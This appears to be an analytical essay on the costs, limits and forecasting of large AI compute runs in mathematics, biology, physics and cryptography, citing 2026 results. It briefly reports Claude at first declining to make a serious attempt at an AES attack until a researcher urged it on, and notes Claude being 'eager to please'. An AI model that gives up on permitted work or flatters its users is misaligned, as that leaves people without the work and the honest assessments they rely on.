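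Rumours already circulate that AI companies have found such things. The Algorithmic Bridge reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson claims to have "specific information" that they are holding back major but harmless cryptographic results, and that he takes seriously the rumours of "breaks that would cause imminent danger". This account is second-hand, and even Aaronson describes the dangerous breaks only as rumours. The article also jokes that AI has "come for" fast factoring, but this is not evidence that anyone has a method for quickly splitting large numbers into primes, which would break some widely used encryption.

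An organisation can still have a good reason to look for a weakness, because finding it first gives people time to replace the system. Suppose attackers would otherwise have a 2% chance of finding the weakness before the system is replaced, and a warning would come early enough to prevent all the damage. If the organisation finds the weakness, the search reduces the expected damage only if the chance of a leak before the replacement is below 2%. If the warning would prevent only half the damage, the chance of a leak must be below 1%. The size of the possible damage affects how much the search is worth, but it doesn't change these thresholds.

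Keeping the written result secret may not protect the method. A model that has found a weakness once can probably find it again, so anyone with access to the model might get the method with the right prompt. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that companies will therefore stop selling access to their strongest models. This is speculation, and a company that wanted to keep its best model to itself could also use the danger as an excuse.

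Secrecy also conflicts with mathematicians' requests that AI companies be open about their models, methods and results. A company can reduce the conflict by showing a dangerous finding to a few outside experts under strict conditions and telling the people who maintain the affected systems. It would lose the publicity that makes a famous theorem worth millions of dollars, so it should agree on these arrangements before the run begins, when it has no result it wants to announce.

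## Problems outside mathematics

In mathematics, software can often check the results of a large run within hours. In most other fields, a run can propose answers much faster than anyone can test them, because someone has to make the protein, build the device or treat the patient. The usefulness of large runs in these fields therefore depends on how long each test takes, how many tests can happen at once and how much a successful test establishes.

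### Five ways to test an answer

The table sorts problems by the test their answers have to pass. The times are rough and vary a lot within each row.

| Test | Example | Time for one test | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | A theorem checked in Lean | Minutes to hours | The formal statement |
| Running code | A faster program, or an attack on a cipher | Seconds to days | Cases the test left out |
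| Simulation | A design for a fusion experiment | Minutes to weeks | The simulated physics |
| Laboratory experiment | A protein that binds to another protein | Weeks to months | Whether it works in a living body |
| Trials in people | A new drug | Years | Rare or late side effects |

Many projects need several of these tests in turn, and a large run can overwhelm the slower ones. Suppose one candidate material in a million has some useful property, and a simulation passes it but also wrongly passes one in 1,000 of the others. Simulating a million candidates then leaves about 1,000 for the laboratory, only one of which works. A laboratory that can make and measure ten a day would need 100 days. With ten times as much computation, the organisation could screen ten million candidates, but the laboratory would then have 10,000 to test, so a more accurate simulation would help much more.

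Fusion researchers depend even more on simulation, because a full experiment needs a very large, expensive machine. Agents like those described for the US Genesis Mission can plan and analyse thousands of simulations. But a long search may find a design that works only because of an error in the simulated physics, just as it can find flaws in a scoring program.

### The limit set by slow steps

Suppose a project takes T years, and computation speeds up a share f of that time by a factor of s. The accelerated part now takes fT/s years, while the rest still takes (1 − f)T. Dividing the old total by the new one gives the overall speed-up:

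1/((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. As s grows, f/s shrinks towards zero, so the overall speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − f).

Consider a ten-year medical project with three years of reading, design and analysis and seven years of experiments and trials. Here f is 0.3.

| Speed of the thinking | Time spent thinking | Whole project | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 3 years | 10 years | 1 |
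| 10 times faster | 0.3 years | 7.3 years | 1.37 |
| 100 times faster | 0.03 years | 7.03 years | 1.42 |
| Instant | 0 | 7 years | 1.43 |

Even if the thinking were instant, seven years of work would remain. The first tenfold speedup in thinking provides most of the possible gain, and going from 10 to 100 times faster saves only about three more months. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, by contrast, the search took 88 hours, and translating the proof into Lean and checking it took 17. With an instant search, the whole job would have been about six times as fast.

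However, the formula treats the slow steps as fixed, which may be too pessimistic, because better thinking could reduce the number of experiments a project needs. Suppose the seven years consist of six half-year rounds of laboratory work followed by four years of trials. If better designs halved the number of rounds, the project would take 5.5 years with instant thinking. Even with no laboratory rounds, the trials would still take four years.

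### Whether better designs mean fewer experiments

Protein design provides good evidence that computation can reduce the number of experiments. A binder is a small protein that attaches tightly to a chosen target, as many modern drugs do. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a campaign in which two of its models designed binders for 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first prompt. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, the campaign used up to 12,500 hours of H100 accelerator time within 48 hours, which would cost about $25,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

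More than 20% of the designs worked, compared with the 10 to 15% that Anthropic considers typical in the field. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test fewer than five designs for each success, rather than seven to ten. The success rate ranged from zero for one target to 90% for another. Most of the targets were standard test cases that researchers had studied extensively, so the results may not carry over to unfamiliar ones.

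The largest reported gain was on RBX1, a protein that helps regulate other proteins. Claude Mythos Preview's designs succeeded 40% of the time, compared with 3.7% for human entrants in an earlier competition, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. That would reduce the average number of tests per success from 27 to 2.5. Anthropic made the comparison, and the human entrants may have had less computation or different aims.

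A higher success rate can reduce the number of tests much more than it shortens the project, because a laboratory can test many designs at once. Suppose it tests 20 in each round and their chances of success are independent. If each design has a 3.7% chance, a round has a 53% chance of producing at least one binder, so the laboratory would need about 1.9 rounds on average. At 40%, it would almost always need only one. The number of tests per success falls by a factor of 11, but the time falls by a factor of about two.

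Other laboratory results from 2026 also fall well short of a finished treatment. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that one of Anthropic's models suggested a protein in *E. coli* as a new target for antimicrobial drugs, and that laboratory tests supported the idea. The biotechnology company Basecamp Research reported that 97% of the antibiotic peptides (short chains of amino acids) designed by its specialist model EDEN were active against dangerous bacteria in the laboratory. One of them worked about as well in infected mice as a last-line antibiotic, according to AAP's *Basecamp Research brings EDEN's antibiotic and vaccine design models to Claude Science*, a company press release. EDEN produced that peptide without further optimisation, so the result owes more to specialised training than to a large run.

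None of these results shortens trials in people, but better drug candidates might fail less often. If one drug in five succeeded in trials rather than one in ten, a company would need half as many trials for each successful drug.

### An enzyme system with an unknown function

In September 2026 Anthropic announced the first result from its new biology laboratory. Claude agents had searched a database for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They found one in viruses that infect bacteria, next to a partner gene and a long series of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic called the new system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

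*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) gives details of the search from Anthropic's technical report, which had not been peer reviewed. The agents started with 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins and worked for 21.5 hours without human input. In 949 sessions, they used 215.6 million tokens and filed 19 reports for people to read. At GPT-6 Astra's price for output tokens, that many tokens would cost about $11,000. By the definitions used for mathematics, this was closer to a sweep than a concentrated run, because the agents had a broad brief and nobody had named ART as the target.

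The find depended partly on luck. The brief did not mention repeats, and one agent noticed them only because it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme. Smartmania's *Claude prošel miliardy genetických záznamů* reports that when Anthropic ran the search ten more times, the agents nearly always found the same enzymes but never read the neighbouring DNA, so they missed the repeats. If each search had a 26% chance of success, ten failures in a row would happen about 5% of the time, so the true chance is probably lower.

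If one search in 11 succeeds, finding the repeats costs about $120,000 on average. The strongest models recognised the repeats at least 90% of the time when the researchers gave them the DNA directly, so telling every agent to read the DNA next to each promising enzyme would have helped far more than repeating the whole search, though that instruction is much easier to think of once someone has found the repeats.

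The laboratory work has established less than the comparison with CRISPR might suggest. Anthropic's scientists showed that cells turn the repeats into a set of short RNA molecules. At the time of the announcement, they had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on those molecules, and they did not know what the system did. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, cites a biologist who says that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part and that the real discovery is working out what it does. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, was more positive and called the work "genuinely intriguing".

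A few days after the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years. He first came across the enzymes in 2022, and a 2023 patent filing covering them names him as a co-inventor. Zimmer reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* that Mestre's group had not yet published its findings, but that Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript with Claude. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said that many people in the field already knew about the systems.

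Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that Claude had not trained on users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to them. Mestre does not claim to have proof of a leak. In Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he finds it more plausible that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

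Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) says that its scientists gave "only high-level direction", but they also supplied five examples of reverse transcriptases, and Zimmer notes that they did not publish the exact prompts. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The objection greatly weakens the claim that the system was new to science, but it has less bearing on whether agents can find such patterns. A better test would use a system that its discoverers had never described to any AI model.

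Even a discovery of this kind would be only a starting point. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London told Scripps News that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Adaptyv Bio, the testing firm, wants to connect general models, specialist design tools and automated laboratories in a loop, so that each experiment informs the next design. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London doubts this will happen soon, because robots can't yet do the awkward one-off tasks that a good student does almost without thinking.

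### Theoretical physics and quantum gravity

Some problems in theoretical physics are similar to mathematics because they consist of long calculations. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz (2026) describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation without touching a file himself. The work took 36 million tokens, more than 110 drafts and over 40 hours of ordinary computing, and produced a paper in two weeks instead of the usual year. The tokens would cost at most $1,800 at Astra's rate, so the professor's time may well have been the larger expense. Schwartz also found Claude "eager to please", which is a serious drawback when no program can check the result.

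OpenAI's *Extending single-minus amplitudes to gravitons* (2026) reports a result closer to quantum gravity. Physicists using GPT-5.2 Pro showed that some interactions between gravitons, the particles that would carry gravity in a quantum theory, can occur under certain conditions. Others had long assumed this class of interactions to be impossible. The result is narrow and falls within an existing framework, and physicists can check it by repeating the calculation.

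According to a claim with no known first-hand source, someone spent 400 million tokens looking for a full theory of quantum gravity and failed. The model, the instructions and the standard for failure are unknown. Even if the claim is true, we could infer little from the failure about a much larger run, because 400 million tokens is only 0.3% of what OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes and would cost about $20,000 at Astra's rate.

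A larger run would still lack a good way to test a proposed theory. The theory has to be consistent and agree with existing measurements, and agents could check much of that by calculation. But several theories might pass these checks, and the effects that would distinguish them are generally far too small for current instruments to detect. Narrower questions with checkable answers, such as the one about gravitons, are much better suited to large runs.

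### Weaknesses in cryptography

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes one of the best-documented large efforts outside pure mathematics. Claude Mythos Preview improved the best known attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. Neither result affects any system in use. Each cost about $100,000 in tokens.

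The HAWK attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify. Several agents worked together, with occasional guidance from one person who was not an expert in that kind of cryptography. Two agents investigated the central idea. One wrongly rejected it as infeasible, and an agent working alone might have stopped there, but the other made it work. After exchanging messages, the two agreed that the attack was effective.

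On AES, Claude at first refused to make a serious attempt and reported that "there's nothing easy to find". A researcher told it that models tend to give up on the problem because they think it is impossible, and Claude rewrote the instructions for its agents. He then set the target and sent three more short messages over the next few days, mostly urging it to keep looking for something worth publishing. The key idea came after several days. By the time Claude had refined the attack, it had written a billion output tokens, less than 1% of the Navier–Stokes total. An early failure may mean only that the agents stopped trying, which is much easier to fix than a lack of ability.

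The AES result was also much harder to check than the HAWK result. The researchers could run the HAWK attack from start to finish and see it work, but nobody can run the AES attack because it would need an impossible amount of data. The search for the AES attack took about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that the method was correct. An instant search would have cut the total only from five weeks to four, a speed-up of 1.25 times. AI might also speed up the checking, for example by formalizing the argument.

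When Anthropic published the two attacks in July, it said its researchers had spent the vast majority of the previous few months verifying Claude's results. They were much more confident about an attack on a weakened version of another cipher, because a desktop computer can carry it out in under an hour. An organisation that wants quick, reliable answers is better off choosing problems where success produces something it can run.

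### AI research as a target

AI research seems well suited to large runs because its experiments take place on computers. Agents can look for a better way to train a model, write faster programs for the chips or reduce the memory that each conversation needs, and other programs can measure the improvement. A successful method can also keep saving money long after the run ends, whereas a theorem might never earn any. If a company spends $1 billion a year on computation, a method that makes all of it 2% more efficient saves $20 million a year. A $10 million run with an even chance of finding such a method would, on average, recover its cost within a year of the method's use.

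Small experiments allow a very fast search. In the training contest described earlier, one machine could have tested all 900 or so variants, one after another, in about 44 hours.

The same search would be impractical with large models. If each training experiment took two weeks, running 900 in sequence would take more than 34 years. A company could run many at once, but each would need its own group of chips, and researchers couldn't use the results of one to design another in the same batch. Researchers therefore usually try ideas on small models and repeat only the best ones at full size, though some improvements disappear in larger models.

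Experiments also use chips that the agents could use. Suppose agents use 100 chip-hours to develop an idea and the experiment uses another 1,000. With 1.1 million chip-hours, a company can try 1,000 ideas. If developing ideas took no computation, it could try 1,100, only 10% more. This is the same limit as before, with f as the agents' share of the computation. If each experiment used only 10 chip-hours, the same change would allow 11 times as many ideas. Large runs should therefore help most with work that agents can test using little computation, such as making a short program faster.

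Jakub Pachocki estimates that an AI system now does a week of his coding in a weekend, which is 3.5 times as fast. If the experiment then takes another week to run, the formula gives a total of nine days instead of 14, so the whole project is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would make the project just twice as fast.

Unlike a medical trial, a computer experiment can be sped up with more chips or a more efficient method. Better agents may also choose more informative experiments, as with protein design. Each success could make the next round of research cheaper, though a 2% saving would pay for only about 2% more experiments. Rapid progress this way would need much larger gains, or many small ones that add up.

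Even then, some tests will remain slow because adding agents doesn't shorten them. Noam Brown's example is testing a model that thinks for a month.

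## What was forecast and what happened

Most people who predicted when AI would first solve a famous open problem expected it later than it happened, some by more than 20 years. A few predicted a date slightly too early, and many of the forecasting questions are still unresolved because of their wording.

### Surveys of experts

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in six leading AI journals and conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 researchers took part. One of the survey's 39 tasks was solving "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem. The combined forecast was an even chance that AI could do this within 27 years, or by about 2050. The figure was 22 years for proving theorems that top mathematics journals would publish.

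About 250 people answered each question. Each person gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The 27-year figure is where the average curve reaches 50%, so the respondents had not ruled out an earlier solution. If the chance were the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would mean about a 7% chance within three years.

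The survey counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year if it chose to. Respondents had to ignore whether any lab would choose to. OpenAI's September 2026 proof therefore shows that the task was feasible by then, and possibly some months earlier.

The wording of such questions greatly affects the answers. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, respondents who had to name a year gave a median of 17 years from then, while the probabilities that others gave for set years implied 34 years. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and they were experts in AI rather than in mathematics or forecasting.

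The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asked a similar question two years later. Its 339 members include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, 277 of them estimated the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics". Their median estimates were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

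The experts disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave more than 81% and another quarter gave less than 30%. The panel's 58 superforecasters, who have a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments, and 1,022 members of the public gave answers similar to the experts'. Knowing a lot about AI seems to have made little difference on this question.

### Prediction sites

Several questions on Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts, were about the same subject. In *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, isinlor (2020) asked whether AI would solve the next one, whenever that happened. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal to publish the result. In *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium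 Prize Problems*, clearthis and Caracoa set a deadline of July 2025.

Manifold, where people bet play money, had a market titled *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* and markets on the same question for 2035 and 2050.

| Question | Date of forecast | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI solves a Millennium problem before July 2025 | November 2024 | 73 | 1% |
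| AI solves one independently and a journal publishes it | January 2025 | 14 | December 2033 |
| The same | August 2025 | 18 | August 2035 |
| The same | June 2026 | 17 | December 2035 |
| AI solves one before 2030 (play money) | July 2025 | Not stated | 31% |
| AI solves one before 2050 (play money) | October 2025 | Not stated | 84% |
| AI solves one before 2035 (play money) | February 2026 | Not stated | 50% |
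| AI solves the next one | November 2025 | 230 | 38% |
| Anyone solves the next one | November 2025 | 61 | September 2031 |
| Anyone solves the Riemann hypothesis | November 2025 | 21 | December 2059 |

The forecast date for an independent AI moved two years later between January 2025 and June 2026, while the models were improving quickly. Metaculus's estimated chance of success before 2030 fell from 39% to about 27%, even though OpenAI had disproved the unit-distance conjecture in May. There were so few forecasters that one or two joining or leaving could have caused the change. The forecast date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis also came from a very small group, and it was 33 years too late if the November proof counts.

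### What individuals expected

In late 2025, Terence Tao came close to describing the October 2026 release. He said in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems* that in the next few years AI would "sweep through the literature" and try conjectures on the scale of thousands. He expected it to solve many of them, including a few "quite high-profile" problems. OpenAI's sweep of about 4,000 problems fits this well, although it produced hundreds of results rather than thousands and came sooner than "the next few years" might suggest. Tao gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the forecast.

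Tao's reported date for the Riemann hypothesis is much harder to interpret. Hindustan Times, in an article about the November proof, says he had theorised a month earlier that humans and AI "might be able to conquer it by 2050". The wording is the reporters', not his. A proof in 2026 is consistent with that forecast, so it would be unfair to count it as a 24-year error. The article adds that some unnamed forecasters had expected the hypothesis to remain open until 2035.

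Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, predicted in an interview with Epoch AI (January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge) that of the Millennium problems "zero will be solved autonomously by an AI in the next ten years". He thought the hardest problems AI could solve at the time were about as hard as those in a contest for school students. When he asked models for ideas on open problems, he said, the answers were "almost always nonsense".

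Whether the Navier–Stokes result refutes his prediction depends on what counts as "autonomously". OpenAI's researchers chose the problems and moved the agents between them, but do not appear to have contributed to the mathematics. Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15% chance of being proved within ten years. He thought a proof might come from adapting André Weil's proof of a similar statement in a setting where functions replace whole numbers. Levent Alpöge and Claude found a proof sooner than he expected. They started from that setting, but used Sergei Stepanov's argument rather than Weil's.

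Litt had also bet Tamay Besiroglu, at odds of three to one, that by early 2030 AI would not be able to write papers worthy of the *Annals of Mathematics*, the leading journal in the field. Under the terms of the bet, the AI had to do so regularly and without help, for about $100,000 a paper. OpenAI's October results cost far less than that, even with a rough allowance for failures. Referees have yet to decide whether any are good enough.

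In *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published on August 10, 2026, Anthropic said it did not expect the techniques behind its result on the zeros of the zeta function to lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One of its employees announced a proof in November. That proof seems to have used other techniques, in which case it would not contradict the August statement.

The August result came from a failed attempt on the hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas without success. After more encouragement, it raised the known lower bound on the proportion of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens, which would cost about $1,550 at GPT-6 Astra's public rate, so the failure was very weak evidence about what a longer effort could achieve.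 Anthropic said that Claude, "like many of us", perhaps underestimates how fast AI is improving.

When OpenAI released its ten results on August 1, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had also tried other major problems, including Millennium problems, without success. In a post quoted by TheZvi, he added that OpenAI "didn't spend a lot on each problem" and could push the computation much further. OpenAI solved Navier–Stokes five weeks later with a far larger budget, but it also had a better model by then, so the result doesn't show that more computation alone would have been enough.

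### Forecasts that ran early

In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that the company and a team of mathematicians were "close to solving" a Millennium problem. According to LEAP, he expected it to take a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. That period ended in July 2026 without a solution. OpenAI's proof came about two months later, so his date was nearly right, though he had expected DeepMind and its collaborators to solve the problem.

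Hassabis's statement was nevertheless among the most useful evidence available. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works on LEAP, called it the biggest influence on his forecast. He gave a 40% chance by 2030, about twice the median for the experts and for the other superforecasters. Many of the experts with low forecasts either didn't mention Hassabis or dismissed what companies say about themselves. One expert instead cited the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

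People who build mathematical AI also made one of the closest forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis. *An AI-human collaboration may solve a Millennium Prize mathematics problem by 2028*, a web note on an interview, apparently from 2024, with Vlad Tenev and Tudor Achim of Harmonic, gives 2029 for a proof of the hypothesis. That date and the 2028 in the title were only two or three years too late. In August 2026, Alberto casually supposed that a successor to Astra would prove the hypothesis "next year", which was a few months too late.

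Company founders are not necessarily the best forecasters. They have reason to be optimistic about their own products, and a group that always predicts rapid progress will look accurate whenever progress is rapid. Optimism about the Riemann hypothesis has also been badly wrong before. Litt says that when Weil proved the similar statement in the 1940s, mathematicians expected a proof of the original to follow soon, but it took about 80 years.

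### Scoring a probability

The Brier score is a standard way to grade forecasts given as probabilities. If a forecaster gives an event probability p, the score is

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave 5% to an event that then happened scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025, while someone who gave it 60% scores 0.16. Always answering 50% earns 0.25.

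The score rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster really believes the chance is q but reports p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The slope of this expression in p is 2(p − q), so the expression is lowest when p equals q. Exaggerating in either direction makes the expected score worse.

One event is weak evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, and one person forecasts 20% while another forecasts 60%. On average the first scores 0.16 and the second 0.32, where lower is better. But if the event happens, as it will one time in five, the first scores 0.64 and the second 0.16. It would take about 16 independent questions of this kind for the better forecaster's expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

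The same few proofs will settle nearly all of the 16 questions about Millennium problems, so the questions are not independent tests. A forecaster who happened to be optimistic about AI in mathematics could do well on all 16.

### When prize rules decide the answer

Many of these questions depend on more than whether AI has produced a correct proof. Mayland explains that, for LEAP's question, a problem counts as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute must wait at least two years after a solution is published in a qualifying outlet. To meet the 2027 deadline, someone had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Nobody did, so the experts' forecast of 10% was too high, even though they were generally too pessimistic about the mathematics. Mayland, who noticed the rule, forecast 2%.

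The 2030 deadline is much less certain to be met. A journal could publish one of the proofs by the end of 2028, and the institute could accept it two years later. But the prize for the Poincaré conjecture, the only one awarded so far, came more than seven years after the proof was published. A similar delay would push a prize for Navier–Stokes or the Riemann hypothesis past 2030.

| Chance given for 2030 | Score if the institute accepts in time | Score if it doesn't |
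|---|---|---|
| 10% (bottom quarter of experts) | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 20% (median expert) | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 40% (Mayland) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| 50% (top quarter of experts) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The experts who gave the lowest probabilities could therefore end up with the best scores because a committee was slow. They may not have had much doubt about AI. An expert who saw a 50% chance of a proof in time, and a 40% chance that the institute would then accept it before the deadline, would also have answered 20%.

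A panel of five specialists would decide whether AI "substantially" assisted. To count the assistance as substantial, they would have to agree that AI's contribution was original and important and probably could not have been produced without AI. Both 2026 proofs seem likely to meet this standard because the models contributed so much of the mathematics.

Metaculus' requirement that the AI operate "independently" is harder to meet. Alpöge guided Claude throughout the Riemann work, and OpenAI's staff redirected the agents during the Navier–Stokes run. If neither result counts as independent, the 2035 median could still be about right. The milestone in the Manifold market on 2030 is a formally accepted proof by a single AI system, and people could argue about whether 10,000 copies of a model are one system.

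### What the forecasters misjudged

Forecasters were most wrong about what AI models would be able to do. Respondents to the 2023 survey had to imagine a well-funded lab and ignore whether it would want to try, so a lack of money or interest cannot explain an estimate of 27 years. They must have expected AI to improve much more slowly than it did, or the problems to be much harder than they were. Some LEAP experts thought solving a Millennium problem would take "entirely new architectures". The AI companies have published nothing to suggest that it did, although they disclose little about how their models work.

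Forecasters also had trouble seeing what existing models could do. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, Alpöge gave the same problems to Claude Fable, which was already available, with a generic prompt and no internet access. TheZvi reports that he had solutions to five within a day. Alpöge knew that AI could solve these problems, which made choosing them much easier, but Claude did not have the answers. Anyone who judged Fable in July by its published results would have underestimated it.

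Better models still mattered. One of the ten results was about quantum games, which the computer scientist Henry Yuen had studied for years. GPT-5.5 had made little progress when he tried it on the problem a month earlier, but Astra and Fable both solved it.

Forecasters seem to have given budgets very little thought. LEAP sorted the experts' reasons into seven themes, including benchmarks, past rates of progress and the nature of the problems, and none was about how much a company might spend on a single problem. Litt discussed computation, but he expected that more of it would help a model try more things rather than have better ideas. The neglect of budgets probably explains less of the error than the models do, since OpenAI's Euler result and most of its October results were cheap.

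The decision in September to spend millions of dollars followed a rumour about a competitor, and forecasters could hardly have predicted it. Without that decision, the Navier–Stokes proof might have come some months later, because other people were already close. An error of a few months is large for a forecast about September 2026 but trivial for one about 2050.

Many forecasters estimated difficulty from history. One Millennium problem had been solved in the 25 years since the prizes began. At that rate, the chance of another solution between September 2025 and the end of 2030 is about 19%, almost exactly the probability the median expert gave for AI solving one. Mayland rejected this rate as too high because most of the problems are much older than the prizes. A rate of one solution in about 100 years would imply only 5%. Both rates come from a time when people did nearly all the work,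 and the question was meant to test whether that would continue.

These averages also treat the problems as equally hard, but the first solution depends on the easiest problem. Specialists had been getting closer to a Navier–Stokes blow-up since 2013, and the official rules allowed the version with an outside force. A forecaster who assessed each problem separately might have given Navier–Stokes a much higher chance than the rest.

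It is harder to say whether forecasters overestimated the difficulty of the Riemann hypothesis or underestimated the model. Litt suggests that the best way to judge a problem's difficulty may be to look at the structure of its proof, though he warns that this makes it too tempting to call anything a machine has solved easy. Mathematicians are still trying to understand the November proof, so they can't yet say how hard the problem was.

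## How to build and judge a forecast of future runs

A testable forecast has to name the problem or field, the organisation, the minimum spending that counts, the date, what counts as solved and who decides. The prediction that AI companies will soon use whole data centres to solve great scientific problems is too vague for anyone to show that it had failed.

### A poor question and a good one

A poor version of the forecast question is "Will AI companies soon use a whole data centre to solve a great scientific problem?" The table replaces each vague part with a checkable condition.

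| | Poor version | Good version |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | A great scientific problem | One problem from a list of 50 outside mathematics, published before January 2027 |
| Least spending | A whole data centre | $100 million of output tokens, at list prices on the day the run starts |
| Organisation | AI companies | Any company, university or government |
| Date | Soon | Result and spending public by December 31, 2028 |
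| Solved | Not defined | Passes the test that the list gives for that problem, and outside experts confirm this by June 30, 2029 |
| Who decides | Nobody | Three named specialists, who answer No if the spending is undisclosed |

The poor version fails because two people could read the same news and reach opposite answers. In late November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a Stanford physicist who also works at OpenAI, published a proposal for a quantum theory of gravity developed with GPT-6 Astra. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that the work took roughly 400 million tokens, so it is probably the origin of the unsourced claim, mentioned earlier, that a search of that size had failed. The proposal is unverified and physicists dispute it, so an enthusiast could call it a breakthrough and a sceptic could call it a failure. Under the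 good version it clearly doesn't count, because 400 million tokens cost about $20,000.

The list also needs a rule for excluding mathematics. A simple one is to leave off any problem that a proof alone would settle. Earlier in November, for example, Astra did most of the detailed proof work on a step towards defining the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics, on a grid of points. Physicists care about the question, but the answer is a proof, so the rule would exclude it. Nathaniel Craig, the physicist who guided the work, calls it "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice".

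Estimating spending requires a rule for pricing unreleased models, such as using the price of the developer's most expensive public model. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, $100 million buys 2 trillion, about 15 times as many as OpenAI used on Navier–Stokes. Human experts should confirm the result. VentureBeat notes that when Anthropic released a proof about the difficulty of algebraic calculations in November, it admitted in its paper that whether the Lean statements matched the claims "was judged only by AI readers". The deadline for confirmation is also later than the one for disclosure, so that the question doesn't resolve as No because a correct result was slow to check, as could happen with the Millennium problems.

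The good version allows any amount of human help, but a question about autonomous AI would need to state how much is allowed. In Metz's *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, OpenAI compares its researchers' role in September to "a bumble bee cross-pollinating across different groups", and people would disagree about whether that counts as autonomy.

Existing forecasting questions range from loose to strict. Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* requires an AI to beat the best mathematicians on every measure, including cost. If there is doubt, the creator will "discuss and delay resolution as needed", so traders also have to predict how that discussion will end. Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on an unsolved math problem* is much better because it depends on a list kept by Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *About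 FrontierMath* (2026) explains that the list sorts open problems into tiers of significance, largely on the advice of an editorial board of mathematicians. The market resolves Yes if AI solves a top-tier problem before any person does, and Epoch decides whether a collaboration between people and AI counts. But Epoch can also add problems to that tier, which makes a Yes more likely.

A forecaster can often replace a vague word with a measurement. *Long list of AI questions* suggests defining "stalled" progress on a test as an improvement of less than 2% in the best score over four years. A forecast with a date and a probability can still be vague. Khoja, in *AI and Its Consequences*, gives an 85% chance that AI will be at least as big a political issue as abortion by the end of 2028, but different polls could give different answers. Khoja also asks whether AI will be among voters' top five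 issues in the 2028 election, and naming a poll would be enough to make that question precise.

### Four events in one forecast

A Yes on the good question requires four things to happen:

- **Capability (C):** some model could solve at least one problem on the list in a run of $100 million or more.
- **Computers (H):** an organisation with such a model has enough chips available in time.
- **Choice (S):** an organisation spends at least $100 million on one of these problems.
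- **Result (R):** the run produces a correct solution, and the organisation discloses both the solution and the spending.

The chance of a Yes is

P(C) × P(H given C) × P(S given C and H) × P(R given C, H and S)

Each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened. The values below are illustrative guesses. The last two columns show the final answer when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

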